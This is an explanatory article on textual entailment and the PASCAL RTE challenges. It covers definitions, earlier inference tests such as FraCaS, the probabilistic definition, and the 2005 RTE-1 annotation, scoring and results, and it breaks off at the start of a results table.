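# The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment challenges and the testing of language understanding

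## What textual entailment is, and how inference was tested before 2004

Recognising textual entailment is a task in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. A system receives two short passages and has to decide whether a person who read the first would conclude that the second is most likely true. From 2005 to 2011 researchers held a yearly contest on this task, the Recognising Textual Entailment challenges, or RTE-1 to RTE-7. Researchers still work on the task, and most of them now call it natural language inference (NLI).

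The text, or T, is the passage that a system has to take as given. The hypothesis, or H, is a statement, usually shorter, that may follow from it. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini, who organised RTE-1, wrote in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) that T entails H if the meaning of H follows from that of T "as would typically be interpreted by people". *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, written by the organisers of the last contest, used what had by then become the standard wording, that T entails H if, typically, "a human reading T would infer that H ...". Under both definitions, entailment depends on what ordinary readers would conclude, using whatever they already know.

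One example from 2005 pairs the text (T) "Guerrillas killed a peasant in the city of Flores" with the hypothesis (H) "Guerrillas killed a civilian". A reader of T will accept H, so the pair counts as entailed. With the same T, the hypothesis "The peasant survived the attack" would make the pair contradicted, because the two cannot both be true. "The guerrillas attacked at night" would make it undetermined, or unknown, because it could be true or false given T. Entailment also has a direction. A reader who knows only that guerrillas killed a civilian cannot infer that the victim was a peasant or that the killing happened in Flores.

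In a two-way task, the system labels each pair "entailed" or "not entailed". A three-way task divides the "not entailed" pairs into contradicted and unknown. RTE-1 was two-way, so it grouped contradicted pairs with unknown ones, as Nairn, Condoravdi and Karttunen pointed out in *Computing relative polarity for textual inference* (2006).

In formal semantics, the study of meaning with the tools of logic, entailment is stricter: T entails H only if H is true in every conceivable circumstance in which T is true, however far-fetched. Another pair from RTE-1 meets the looser definition but not the strict one. T mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed Cardinal Juan Jesus Posadas Ocampo, and H is that the cardinal died in 1993. In theory, he could have been badly wounded in the shootout and died of his wounds in 1994, which would make T true and H false. The organisers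 recognised this but still marked the pair as entailed, because the context implies that he died that year.

The linguist Lauri Karttunen gives a subtler example in *Word Play* (2007). Someone who reads in a report that the president was able to attend a meeting may fairly conclude that the president attended. Yet the writer can add "but decided not to" without contradiction. Semanticists call this an invited inference and distinguish it from entailment, though a typical reader does not. From 2005 onward, researchers disagreed about how much of this looser kind of inference a test should accept.

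### Scores and baselines

To score a system, researchers compare its answers with a gold standard, the answers that human annotators gave to the same pairs. The usual measures are these:

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all pairs that the system gets right | 480 right out of 800: 60% |
| Precision | Of the pairs the system marks as entailed, the share that really are | 80 marked, 60 of them rightly: 75% |
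| Recall | Of the pairs that really are entailed, the share the system finds | 100 entailed, 60 found: 60% |
| F-measure | Harmonic mean of precision P and recall R: 2PR / (P + R) | 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 = 0.67 |
| Kappa | Agreement between annotators (A), corrected for the agreement expected by chance (C): (A − C) / (1 − C) | A = 0.80, C = 0.50: 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60 |
| Baseline of a balanced test | Accuracy of giving every pair the same answer | 400 of 800 entailed: 50% |

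On a balanced test, where half the pairs are entailed, a system that guesses at random will score 50% on average. With 800 pairs, its score will fall between about 46.5% and 53.5% nineteen times out of twenty, so a score of 52% is little evidence that a system can recognise entailment.

Accuracy is misleading when entailed pairs are rare. If only 5 pairs in 100 are entailed, a system that rejects every pair is 95% accurate but finds none of them, so researchers use precision and recall for such data. They combine the two into an F-measure using the harmonic mean, because it stays close to the lower figure. A system with perfect precision and 10% recall has an F-measure of 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.55.

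Kappa measures how much annotators agree beyond what would be expected by chance. Two people who each answer "entailed" half the time, without reading the pairs, will still agree on about half of them, so chance could account for part of a raw agreement of 80%.

### Contests around 2000

Around 2000, researchers mostly measured progress in language technology one application at a time. The Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), a series with US government funding that ended in 1998, tested information extraction, which means filling in a fixed form from free text. For example, a system would read news reports of attacks and enter the attacker, the victim and the place, and the scorers compared its forms with forms that people had filled in. Question answering had its own track from 1999 at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US standards institute NIST, and from 2003 at the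 Cross-Language Evaluation Forum (CLEF), TREC's European counterpart.

All of these applications need inference. A system looking for killings of civilians, for example, has to recognise that a sentence about the killing of a peasant describes one. But inference was never scored separately, since the final score also depended on how well the system found names, parsed sentences and searched documents. Cooper, Crouch and colleagues (1996) surveyed the applications of the time in *Using the Framework* and knew of no commercial one with a substantial semantic component. They wrote that most of what seemed semantic in information extraction was hand-coded pattern matching, though many MUC participants had found that working out what pronouns and similar expressions refer to improved their results considerably.

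Parsing, the analysis of a sentence's grammatical structure, was easier to test. Researchers could run a parser on newspaper sentences, most often from the *Wall Street Journal*, that linguists had analysed by hand, and count how much it got right, whatever application the parser was meant for. Dagan, Glickman and Magnini used parsing as their example when they argued in the PASCAL proceedings for one inference task to serve many applications.

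### Earlier tests of inference

Linguists had been collecting entailments on paper for decades. Karttunen recalls giving a talk in 1970 that sorted verbs by what they commit a writer to. For example, "managed to solve the problem" entails that the person solved it, while "failed to solve the problem" entails that they did not. The paper had no implementation or evaluation, and Karttunen doubted that a conference in 2007 would have accepted it.

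FraCaS (Framework for Computational Semantics), a European project of the mid-1990s, turned such judgements into test items. Its members, Cooper and colleagues, held that the ability to draw inferences is a large part of semantic competence, and that inference tasks are therefore the best way to test it. The tester gives the system some input and a claim, both in ordinary sentences, and asks whether the claim follows. The same test therefore works for systems that represent meaning in quite different ways.

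The set has 346 problems on nine topics, by MacCartney's count in *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, a later machine-readable version. Quantifiers ("every", "few", "at most ten") account for 80 of them and reference to time for 75. The answer is "yes" in 180 cases, "don't know" in 94 and "no" in 31. The other 41 have none of these standard answers, though some have another, such as "Not many". More than half the problems have a single premise. For example, "Some delegates finished the survey on time" entails that some delegates finished the survey. If the premise and conclusion are swapped, the answer is "don't know", since the delegates may have finished late. If no delegate finished the report, the answer to whether any delegate finished it on time is "no". The quantifier therefore affects whether a phrase like "on time" can be safely dropped or added.

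Cooper and colleagues insisted on including claims that do not follow, because a system that always answered "yes" would do well on a test without them. Such claims are difficult for programs that look for a logical proof. First-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can determine for every claim whether it follows. When a program has not found a proof, there may be no way to tell whether it should keep looking. Cooper and colleagues suggested that testing could begin with claims that either follow or can be refuted. They eventually wanted to include claims that are neither, since people see at once that countless things do not follow from what they have just read.

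The project never ran a system on its problems. AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025) note this in a survey of language-understanding benchmarks and add that the set is too small for results on it to generalise far. Only 8 problems deal with verbs, for instance, so a single answer changes the score for that topic by 12.5 percentage points. The semanticists also invented the sentences themselves, building each around one construction, so a good score would be little evidence that a system could handle newspaper prose.

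Newspaper prose is where Monz and de Rijke, in *Light-Weight Entailment Checking for Computational Semantics*, began in 2001. They thought that semanticists should stop waiting for perfect parsers and see how far the available tools would go. Their method ignores grammar altogether and treats each paragraph as a bag of words. A word that occurs in n of the N paragraphs about an event gets the weight log(N/n), so that "the" counts for almost nothing and a rare name for a lot. The entailment score is then

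score(T, H) = total weight of the words that T and H share / total weight of the words in H

and the system declares an entailment if the score passes some threshold. Since only the words of H appear in the denominator, the score has a direction. For two agency reports of an airliner crash in Taipei, a long Associated Press paragraph scored 0.52 as the text for a shorter Reuters one, and the reverse pair scored 0.08.

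Monz and de Rijke tried this on 69 news stories about 21 events. For each event they picked two stories, and one person rated whether each paragraph in one entailed each paragraph in the other, in both directions, for a total of 12,083 pairs. Only 89 were full entailments, and another 501 were partial. If partial entailments count as correct, the best threshold was about 0.2, with a precision of 0.33, a recall of 0.48 and an F-measure of about 0.39. These scores are low, but picking pairs at random would have given a precision of only about 0.05. The scores are probably somewhat too high, because Monz and de Rijke chose the threshold on the same stories on which they reported the results. With a single judge, they also had no measure of agreement. They wondered whether they had measured entailment at all or only a shared topic, since the two often coincide in news reports of the same event.

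They need not coincide. "No civilians were killed in the Najaf suicide bombing" and "Two civilians died in the Najaf suicide bombing" contradict each other, although six of the eight words in the second sentence also occur in the first. The example comes from *Entailment, Intensionality and Text Understanding*, a 2003 paper by Condoravdi, Crouch and colleagues at the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). They proposed the detection of entailment and contradiction as a standard measure for systems that process text. They called it a "minimal, necessary criterion" of understanding, meaning that anyone who misses the contradiction between two such sentences cannot have understood them.

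Condoravdi and colleagues did not claim that drawing the right inferences is sufficient for understanding a text. Understanding also means knowing what the world would be like if the text were true, and comparing one text with another does not test that directly. They also worried that correct inferences might be only a symptom of understanding, which a system could fake. They compared this to hiding measles spots with make-up. The spots also go when the patient recovers, so counting them is a bad way to measure a cure. Their answer to this worry relied partly on intuition and partly on logic, where the rules for proving one sentence from another are tied to an account of the situations that would make each sentence true. The argument from logic is reassuring about systems that reason with logic, but not about systems that count shared words.

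The measure was practical because one can judge whether two texts contradict each other without specifying an application. In a dialogue system, a developer can hardly tell how much of the success comes from language processing, because a narrow enough task makes up for a lot of bad processing. The group also had a use for such judgments. Technicians had written between 30,000 and 40,000 tips on repairing printers and copiers, and over the years the collection had filled up with duplicates and conflicting advice. Some of the duplicates were hard to spot. For example, "Corrosion caused intermittent electrical contact" can describe the same fault as "Corrosion prevented continuous electrical contact", which a reader can see without technical knowledge. But corrosion that prevents continuous contact does not necessarily prevent contact, so a program that freely drops adjectives will make mistakes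 after a verb like "prevent". Verbs that take a clause as their object raise similar problems, and 453 of the 1,586 sentences the group inspected contained at least one such verb.

Condoravdi and colleagues drew two lessons from the FraCaS problems. Isolated sentences are often ambiguous, with no obvious way to mark the intended reading, and it is extraordinarily hard to write an inference that needs no knowledge of the world. They preferred whole texts in which annotators would mark only which sentences entail or contradict which, but no such material existed. Their own prototype had a development set of some 1,300 tips, including 15 pairs with known entailments or contradictions, and no separate test data. They had no accuracy figure for the prototype's inferences, but its grammar reached 80% accuracy on *Wall Street Journal* sentences when the parser had to choose the most probable analysis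 itself.

PASCAL (Pattern Analysis, Statistical Modelling and Computational Learning) paid for the annotation that a shared test of entailment needed and brought competitors together. It was a Network of Excellence, a form of European Union funding that links research groups in different countries. Its field was machine learning in general, and language was one of several interests. It sponsored open challenges, for which organisers released data and any group could enter a system. The volume on its 2005 round, which Dagan, Dolan and colleagues (2009) cite in *Recognizing textual entailment*, covers textual entailment, the recognition of objects in images and the estimation of how uncertain a prediction is.

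## 2004: one task proposed for many applications

The idea of a single entailment task for many applications comes from Ido Dagan and Oren Glickman of Bar-Ilan University in Israel, who presented it in *Probabilistic textual entailment* (Dagan and Glickman, 2004) at a PASCAL workshop in Grenoble in January 2004. By September they and Bernardo Magnini, of the Italian research centre ITC-irst, were looking for competitors, and Glickman sent a call for participation, *Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE) Challenge* (Glickman, 2004), to mailing lists of language researchers. *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006) later set out the reasoning in full.

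Their argument starts from variability, which means that people can express one meaning in many wordings. In one pair from the call, the text says that Yahoo "took over search company Overture Services Inc last year" and the hypothesis is "Yahoo bought Overture". A program that searches for "bought" will miss the text. Variability is the counterpart of ambiguity, where one wording has several meanings. *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis, 2009) gives the example "A bomb exploded near the French bank". This sentence entails that a bomb exploded near a building if "bank" means a financial institution, but not if it means a riverbank. The relation between wordings and meanings is therefore many-to-many, and a system cannot get from one to the other by comparing strings.

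Every application that looks for information in text has this problem, and in 2004 researchers mostly worked on it separately for each application. Many question-answering systems added related words to the search query from WordNet, a large database of English word meanings. *A Probabilistic Classification Approach for Lexical Textual Entailment* (Glickman, Dagan and Koppel, 2005) reports that some of these systems gave the added words the same weight as the original ones. Other researchers collected patterns with similar meanings, such as "X wrote Y" and "X is the writer of Y", usually without recording which pattern follows from which.

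At least once, two groups invented the same method. In *A Probabilistic Setting and Lexical Cooccurrence Model for Textual Entailment*, Glickman and Dagan (2005) point out that Saggion and colleagues, in 2004 work on question answering, independently arrived at the word-overlap score of Monz and de Rijke. Glickman and Dagan place the earlier work in summarisation research. The later version does not divide by the total weight of the words in H. That total is the same for every candidate passage for a given question, so dividing by it would change the scores but not their order.

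Even researchers who knew of each other's work had no good way to compare it, because they had only the scores of finished applications. If a list of synonyms raises a question-answering system's score by three points, and a set of learned patterns raises an information-extraction system's score by five, these gains don't show which resource handles variability better.

Dagan, Glickman and Magnini proposed to separate inference from the applications and give everyone the same pairs of texts. They hoped that a community would form around the task, as had happened in parsing, which had its own standard conference sessions. In the longer run they expected entailment "engines", general modules that any application could call with a T and an H, much as it calls a parser with a sentence, to get a decision. If someone improved the engine while working on question answering, developers of summarisers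 would benefit too. In a later talk, *Textual entailment as a framework for applied semantics*, Dagan suggested that entailment might become a comprehensive framework for practical research on meaning. By 2011 the Bar-Ilan group had built an engine, BIUTEE, which appears in the slides of Dagan (2011). The challenges did not try entailment inside an application until 2009.

The plan works only if the inferences that applications need can be restated as decisions about whether T entails H. The founders thought the major ones could be, and they called the task's suitability a hypothesis.

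### Turning applications into pairs

The main example is the question "Who painted 'The Scream'?" Suppose a search engine returns a news report that "Norway's most famous painting, 'The Scream' by Edvard Munch," was recovered almost three months after its theft from an Oslo museum. The system picks "Edvard Munch" as a candidate answer and substitutes it for "who" to form the statement "Edvard Munch painted 'The Scream'". If the report (T) entails this statement (H), the system can answer "Edvard Munch".

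The entailment check is most useful when a passage offers several candidate answers. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis take the question "Who sculpted the Doryphoros?" and a passage about this Greek statue that names three people. Polykleitos designed the statue, while Francis Haskell and Nicholas Penny are modern writers whom the passage cites on its reception. The system substitutes each name for "who" to form three hypotheses, such as "Francis Haskell sculpted the Doryphoros", and tests each against the passage as T. Counting shared words does not help, because the passage also mentions "the sculpted form" of the human body and so contains every word of all three hypotheses.

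A text can answer a question even when it is mainly about something else. The founders' earlier paper in the PASCAL proceedings pairs the question "What does Peugeot manufacture?" with a text about a visit by the politician Jean Chrétien to "Peugeot's newly renovated car factory". A reader infers from the words "car factory" alone that Peugeot manufactures cars.

In information extraction, the target relation stays the same from one document to the next. Someone who wants a database of takeovers can write it as "X acquired Y". When a system reads that C&D Technologies "has closed the acquisition of Datel", it fills the slots with the two names and tests whether the text entails "C&D Technologies acquired Datel Inc." This example comes from Glickman's call, which also gives one where slot-filling goes wrong. "The National Institute for Psychobiology in Israel was established in May 1971" contains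 every word of "Israel was established in May 1971" but does not entail it.

Information retrieval fits less well. Most people search with keywords such as "jaguar habitat", which no text can entail because they are not statements. Dagan and colleagues claimed the reduction only for queries that express a relation between things. In one of their pairs, H is "Google goes public" and T is a headline about Google filing for its initial public offering. The annotators marked the pair as entailed, although a company can file for an offering and then withdraw it. Anyone searching for news of the offering would want that document, so the annotators may have been judging relevance as much as entailment.

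A program that summarises several news stories about the same event has to avoid repetition, so it can leave out any sentence that the summary already entails. In one pair from the same paper, T places the first settlements on the site of Jakarta at the mouth of the river Ciliwung, "perhaps as early as the 5th century AD". H omits the river and the word "perhaps". A summary that contains T does not need H, but replacing T with H would lose the river and make the date sound more certain than it is. The program must therefore determine the direction of the entailment as well as how similar the sentences are.

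Evaluators usually compare a machine translation with a reference translation by a person, and the founders required each to entail the other. Suppose the reference is "The minister resigned on Friday". If the machine produces "The minister resigned", the reference entails it, but it does not entail the reference because the day is missing. "The minister resigned on Friday after a scandal" entails the reference, but the reference does not entail it because it adds the scandal. Requiring entailment in both directions therefore rules out translations that lose or add information.

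A translation pair in the 2005 data shows why shared words are a poor substitute for recognising entailment. T is "The economy created 228,000 new jobs after a disappointing 112,000 in June", and H is "The economy created 228,000 jobs after disappointing the 112,000 of June". Ten of the eleven words in H also occur in T, but H means that the economy let down 112,000 people or things. The annotators marked the pair as not entailed.

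### Entailment as a rise in probability

Several of these inferences are uncertain, and the founders wanted a definition that allowed for this. They also wanted scores that meant the same thing in every system. An overlap score of 0.52, for example, does not mean H has a 52% chance of being true.

Glickman and Dagan imagine a source that produces texts. (They write t and h for a particular text and hypothesis, and keep the capitals for the sets of all texts and all hypotheses.) Whenever the source produces a text t, it also produces a possible world w, which assigns every hypothesis h the value 1 for true or 0 for false. Readers see the text but not the world. The symbol Tr_h stands for the truth value of h in that hidden world. P(Tr_h = 1) is then the probability that h is true before anyone has read the text, and P(Tr_h = 1 | t) is the probability that h is true given that the source has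 produced t. The text entails the hypothesis, written t ⇒ h, if

P(Tr_h = 1 | t) > P(Tr_h = 1)

A text t entails a hypothesis h if reading t makes h more probable. The probability of h given t then also serves as a measure of confidence in h.

In an example with invented numbers, a source has produced 1,000 texts, each about a different person, and 100 of these people speak French. Before anyone reads the text about John, the probability of "John speaks French" is therefore 0.10. Twenty of the texts say that the person was born in France, and 18 of those 20 people speak French. If John's text is one of these, the probability rises to 18/20 = 0.90, so "John was born in France" entails "John speaks French", a pair that Glickman and Dagan use themselves. Another 40 texts say that the person took French at school, and 12 of those people speak it. If John's text is one of these instead, the probability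 is 12/40 = 0.30, which is low but three times the original 0.10. Under the definition, this text also entails "John speaks French", though few readers would conclude from it that he does.

The annotators of the challenge worked with the "most likely true" rule instead, which asks how probable H is after reading, while the probabilistic definition compares the probability before and after. The two can disagree in both directions:

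| Text | Hypothesis | Probability before | Probability after | Does the text raise it? | Is H most likely true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John was born in France | John speaks French | 0.10 | 0.90 | Yes | Yes |
| John took French at school | John speaks French | 0.10 | 0.30 | Yes | No |
| John has a brother | John can read | 0.95 | 0.95 | No | Yes |
| John left school at nine | John can read | 0.95 | 0.80 | No | Yes |

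In the last two rows H is probably true, but the text gives no reason to think so. The annotators' rule is presumably meant to exclude such cases, since it refers to what a reader would infer. Korman, Mack and colleagues show in *Defining Textual Entailment* that its wording does not fully do so. Someone who reads "Lions are dangerous" can correctly infer "I am reading something right now", though this has nothing to do with lions. The probabilistic definition excludes this case because the text does not raise the probability of the hypothesis, which is the same whatever the text says.

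No text can entail a hypothesis that was certain from the start, because nothing can raise a probability of 1. In formal semantics, by contrast, every text entails every tautology, since a tautology is true in all circumstances. Glickman and Dagan accepted this difference because there is no need to look for texts that support a tautology.

They also saw that a small rise in probability is not enough in practice. Applications, they wrote, would typically require P(Tr_h = 1 | t) to be high, because answers with a 30% chance of being right would be of little use. A workable rule therefore requires the text to raise the probability of the hypothesis and the resulting probability to be high.

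In an experiment on Reuters news stories, Glickman and colleagues nevertheless had their program accept a hypothesis whenever the text raised its probability at all. They paired each of 50 hypotheses with 20 candidate texts, and told human judges to accept a hypothesis only if they could infer it "with high confidence". The program agreed with the judges on an average of 70% of the texts for each hypothesis, whereas rejecting every pair would have given 52%. Other thresholds would have done hardly any better. This is weak evidence that readers accept any rise in probability, because the program could only estimate probabilities roughly from the words that tend to occur together in news stories.

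The definition also makes the probability depend on someone having written the text, not just on the text being true. Glickman and Dagan illustrate this with the text "His father was born in Italy" and the hypothesis "He was born in Italy". Most people whose fathers were born in Italy were born there too. But writers seldom mention where someone's father was born unless it is notable, and most people whose fathers they describe as Italian-born were themselves born elsewhere. A quick web search seemed to confirm this. They conclude that the text does not entail the hypothesis.

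That conclusion does not follow from their definition. If most people with a reported Italian-born father were born outside Italy, the probability of the hypothesis given the text is below one half, but it may still be higher than it was without the text. Suppose 1% of all the people in the source's texts were born in Italy, compared with 20% of those with a reported Italian-born father. The text then makes the hypothesis twenty times more probable, so it entails the hypothesis under the definition. The example fits the annotators' rule better, since a careful reader would not infer that the man was most likely born in Italy.

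### What the reduction leaves out

An entailment engine performs only part of each of these applications. To answer the question about "The Scream", a system first has to find the report about the theft among millions of documents. It then has to recognise that the answer to "who" is a person, find the names of people in the report and turn the question into a statement. If it fails at any of these steps, the engine does not receive the right pair. The system also needs a way to choose among correct answers, because the report entails "Someone painted 'The Scream'", but "someone" is not a useful answer.

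The decision about a single pair may also matter less in a real system than in a test. A system with access to the whole web can often avoid a difficult inference by finding the same thing stated more plainly on another page, but in the challenge it has to work with the one T it is given.

In summarisation, too, a sentence can follow from the text without being worth including. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis quote a news sentence about an 82-year-old mother superior who, according to a man in the story, will attend a hearing on Friday. A person had shortened it to "Mother Catherine, 82, the mother superior, will attend." The original also entails many other short sentences, including one that gives only her age. An entailment engine could confirm that each follows, but a summarisation program would need further methods to weigh the space each saves against the information it loses.

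The paper also distinguishes recognising entailment from generating it. A recogniser receives both T and H, but an information-extraction system looking for bombings cannot test every sentence on the web against "X was bombed". It helps if the system already has other wordings to search for, such as "explosion destroyed X". A test of finished T-H pairs does not measure whether a system can produce such wordings. Dagan acknowledged in 2011 that researchers had so far used entailment mostly for recognition, and argued that a unified approach would also require generation.

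The founders left out the other steps so that the scores would reflect inference alone. A shared set of pairs also made it easier to take part. The call invited machine learning researchers, who could now work on inference without first building a search engine.

However, a score on such pairs does not carry over to an application, as Dagan and colleagues acknowledged. One reason they gave is that the test had equal numbers of entailed and non-entailed pairs, while an application may see a very different mix. Suppose an engine is right about 80% of both kinds, and so scores 80% on the balanced test. A search then supplies it with 1,000 passages, of which 10 entail the answer. The engine accepts 8 of these 10 but also 198 of the other 990, so only about 4% of the passages it accepts entail the answer.

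Entailment in both directions is not enough even to judge a finished translation. A translation can convey the right information in clumsy or ungrammatical language, and Dagan's slides on translation list fluency separately from the evaluation of meaning. The 2005 pairs did not test fluency, and the annotators sometimes corrected the grammar of the machine's output before using it. They also ignored tense throughout the data, because T and H might come from documents of different dates. Translation evaluators cannot ignore tense, since translating "the minister has resigned" as "the minister will resign" is a serious error.

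Two sentences can also entail each other without meaning the same thing if entailment only requires the inferred sentence to be "most likely true". Karttunen's "was able to attend" and the simpler "attended" are an example. Shared background knowledge can also produce mutual entailment between sentences that differ in meaning. Readers can infer "Police in Norway's capital found the painting" from "Police in Oslo found the painting", and the reverse, but a translator who swapped them would be rewriting the text.

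In other cases the standard is too strict. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis describe a translation system that has to translate "Cisco filed a lawsuit against Apple for patent violation" but has not encountered the phrase "file a lawsuit" before. If it can recognise that filing a lawsuit against someone for something entails accusing them of it, it can translate "Cisco accused Apple of patent violation" instead. The result leaves out the lawsuit, so it does not entail the original. It may still be better than a garbled translation of the whole sentence, but a test that fails both cannot show this.

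## 2005: the first challenge

RTE-1 ended with a workshop in Southampton in April 2005. Competitors received 567 pairs with answers for developing their systems and 800 more for the test. Annotators working for Dagan and colleagues collected the pairs, mostly from news, in seven application settings. Five correspond to the applications in the founders' argument, with "comparable documents" (reports of the same story) standing in for summarisation. The other two are reading comprehension, modelled on a school exercise, and paraphrase acquisition, in which programs use large collections of text to learn which phrases can replace each other. In every setting, the text entails the hypothesis in half the pairs.

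| Setting | How the annotators made a pair | Development pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable documents | Matched sentences with words in common from different reports of one story | 98 | 150 |
| Reading comprehension | Wrote a statement about a news text, as for a high-school test | 103 | 140 |
| Question answering | Took a passage that a question-answering system offered, and turned question and answer into a statement | 90 | 130 |
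| Information extraction | Took a sentence that seemed to report a killing, a purchase or the like, and stated the relation plainly | 70 | 120 |
| Machine translation | Paired a machine's translation with a person's | 54 | 120 |
| Information retrieval | Used a statement as a web search query, and took a passage from the results | 70 | 90 |
| Paraphrase acquisition | Applied an automatically learned rule to a news sentence | 82 | 50 |

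The development figures come from a paper by Diana Pérez and Enrique Alfonseca in the PASCAL proceedings, and the test figures follow from the accuracies that competitors reported for each setting. The proportions differ between the two sets, so a system tuned on the development pairs was tested on a different mix. Paraphrase acquisition, for example, supplies 14% of the development pairs but only 6% of the test pairs.

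### How a pair got its label

One pair began as the news sentence "The girl was found in Drummondville". An annotator applied a rule from a paraphrase program, that "X was found in Y" implies "Y contains X". The rule works for "arsenic was found in drinking water", but here it produced "Drummondville contains the girl". The annotator used the news sentence as T and the new sentence as H, and marked the pair as not entailed. A second judge, who saw only the two sentences, then labelled the pair independently. A pair entered the data only if the two judges agreed and the organiser who reviewed the agreed pairs had no objection.

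The annotators ignored tense and accepted H only if all of it followed from T, so a single unsupported detail made a pair false. The inference did not have to be certain. In one pair, T mentions a government claim that two out of three Americans are fat, and the annotators accepted H even though it states this as a fact. They had instructions to avoid vaguer cases, in which H might be true but was not clearly very likely.

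Judges could also use the background knowledge that readers of news share, such as that a company has a CEO and that the CEO is an employee. They could not assume highly specific facts, such as that Yahoo paid 1.63 billion dollars for Overture. The boundary depends partly on H. One T describes Yemen as an Arab state, and H is "The national language of Yemen is Arabic". A judge could use general knowledge about Arab states and the Arabic language, but not the fact that Yemen's language is Arabic, because that is what the pair tests. If H were that someone who grew up in Yemen speaks Arabic, the same fact might be acceptable background.

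Annotators also often shortened H and sometimes T. They replaced pronouns with the names they stood for, so each pair could be read on its own. This meant that a system did not have to work out who "he" or "she" was, which it would have to do in a real document.

The annotators chose the pairs for variety rather than at random, limited the number of very difficult ones and tried to prevent word overlap from giving away the answer. Dagan and colleagues gave this as another reason why scores on the pairs do not carry over to applications. In the PASCAL proceedings, Samuel Bayer and colleagues at MITRE, an American research organisation, reported on which inferences the annotators had favoured. Two of the team reviewed the 140 entailed pairs in one part of the development data and classed 131 (94%) as paraphrases, like "Bill was killed by John" for "John murdered Bill". The other nine required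 a further conclusion, like "Bill is dead".

### A third of the pairs discarded

The two judges agreed on roughly 80% of the pairs, a kappa of 0.6, and the organisers discarded the other 20%. The organiser who reviewed the remaining pairs removed a further 13% of the original total because they might seem controversial. Together these steps removed about a third of the pairs and left 1,367, so the annotators must have created about 2,000. Both judges had given the same answer on more than 250 of the discarded pairs.

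This weakens any claim that RTE-1 measured ordinary inference. The challenge defined entailment by what a person would typically infer, but for a fifth of the pairs, two people disagreed. The remaining pairs test whether a system can make inferences that readers readily agree on.

Such a restriction is reasonable because a system's answer to a pair that divides readers is little evidence of how well the system works, and Dagan and colleagues wanted judgments that different research groups would accept. But applications cannot discard the difficult cases. A question-answering system has to accept or reject every passage it retrieves, including those on which its users would disagree, and no system could satisfy all of them. A system that gave the shared answer on every pair where two judges agreed could match only one of them on each of the remaining 20%, so it would agree with each judge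 on 90% of the pairs on average.

Several competitors labelled part of the final data themselves and came close to the gold standard. Johan Bos and Katja Markert, of the universities of Edinburgh and Leeds, matched it on 95% of the whole test set. Linguists at Microsoft Research matched it on 96% of 295 test pairs, and a judge at MITRE matched it on 91% of 70 development pairs. High agreement is to be expected because the organisers had removed the disputed pairs, and the Microsoft linguists counted only pairs that they thought could be decided from grammar alone. Bayer and colleagues at MITRE found their 91% "somewhat troubling" for data that the organisers had already cleaned.

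The same group had also judged about 1,000 pairs of its own, each with the opening of a news story as T and its headline as H. Even with a trial round and extra written guidelines, its judges agreed on only 81% of the pairs. In one pair, T reports that Shanghai's Hongqiao Airport "has performed safe operation" for some 2,600 days, and H is the headline that the airport "Operates Smoothly". One judge decided that T entailed H and another did not, and Bayer and colleagues could not imagine guidelines that would settle the question. Some of the disagreements came from messy data, such as headlines that included bylines by mistake. Still, two groups found agreement of about 80% on different material, so the disputes in RTE-1 were probably not just due to careless annotation.

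The filtering also left some doubtful labels in place. In one test pair, T is a report that a man sobbed as he was charged with killing his son, and H is the claim that he killed his son. The gold-standard label is entailment. The Microsoft linguists objected because being charged with a killing does not prove that he did it.

### Scoring answers by confidence

Each group could submit up to two sets of answers, called runs. For each pair it answered, a system chose true or false and could add a confidence between 0 and 1. The organisers allowed systems to skip pairs because they wanted to encourage methods that handled only some kinds of entailment. Groups could also collect synonyms for the particular words in the test set if their method was general, but nobody checked that it was.

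Besides accuracy, the organisers calculated a confidence-weighted score (cws). They sorted a system's n answers from the most to the least confident, worked out the share of correct answers down to each rank i, and took the average of these shares:

cws = (1/n) × Σ (number correct among the first i answers) / i, for i from 1 to n

Suppose that a system gives five answers and that the first, second and fourth are correct:

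| Rank by confidence | Correct? | Correct so far | Share correct so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 2 | Yes | 2 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| 3 | No | 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 4 | Yes | 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | No | 3 | 3/5 = 0.60 |

The average of the last column is 0.80, while the accuracy is 60%. If the system had ranked the same answers in the opposite order, the shares would be 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and 3/5, and the score would fall to 0.39. The first answer has the most influence because it enters all five shares, whereas the fifth enters only one. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the score equals the accuracy on average. A cws well above the accuracy therefore suggests that a system tends to rank its correct answers above its wrong ones.

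Dagan and colleagues also called this measure average precision, but it differs from the usual average precision in information retrieval. The usual measure would count only entailed pairs as successes, and a system would have to rank them above the rest. In RTE-1, a correct "false" counted as much as a correct "true".

### The results

Seventeen groups took part. Sixteen submitted a total of 28 system runs, and the group from Microsoft Research submitted human judgments. According to the results table in the PASCAL proceedings, 25 of the runs covered the whole test, with accuracies from 49.5% to 58.6%. Nine of these runs scored 53.5% or lower, which guessing could plausibly produce. MITRE and Bar-Ilan shared the best result, each with 469 correct answers out of 800, 69 more than guessing would produce on average. The highest cws for a full run was 0.686, from a Stanford system with an accuracy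 of only 55.2%.

The table also lists a run with an accuracy of 70%, but it answered only 19% of the test, so this was not the best score of the challenge. Pérez and Alfonseca, of the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid, submitted it. They used BLEU, which scores machine translations by the word sequences they share with a human translation. BLEU had worked best on comparable documents in the development data, so they submitted one run on the whole test and another on only the 150 comparable-document pairs. The first run had an accuracy of 49.5%, slightly below the 50% baseline. It had also scored 70% on the comparable documents, so the second run did not improve on it and only left out the other six settings.

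Most systems did much better on comparable documents than elsewhere, with accuracies of up to 87% and a cws of up to 0.95. The figures for the Bar-Ilan system, which estimated from web pages how strongly words go together, and for the full Madrid run show how much this could affect the total:

| Setting | Test pairs | Bar-Ilan accuracy | Madrid accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
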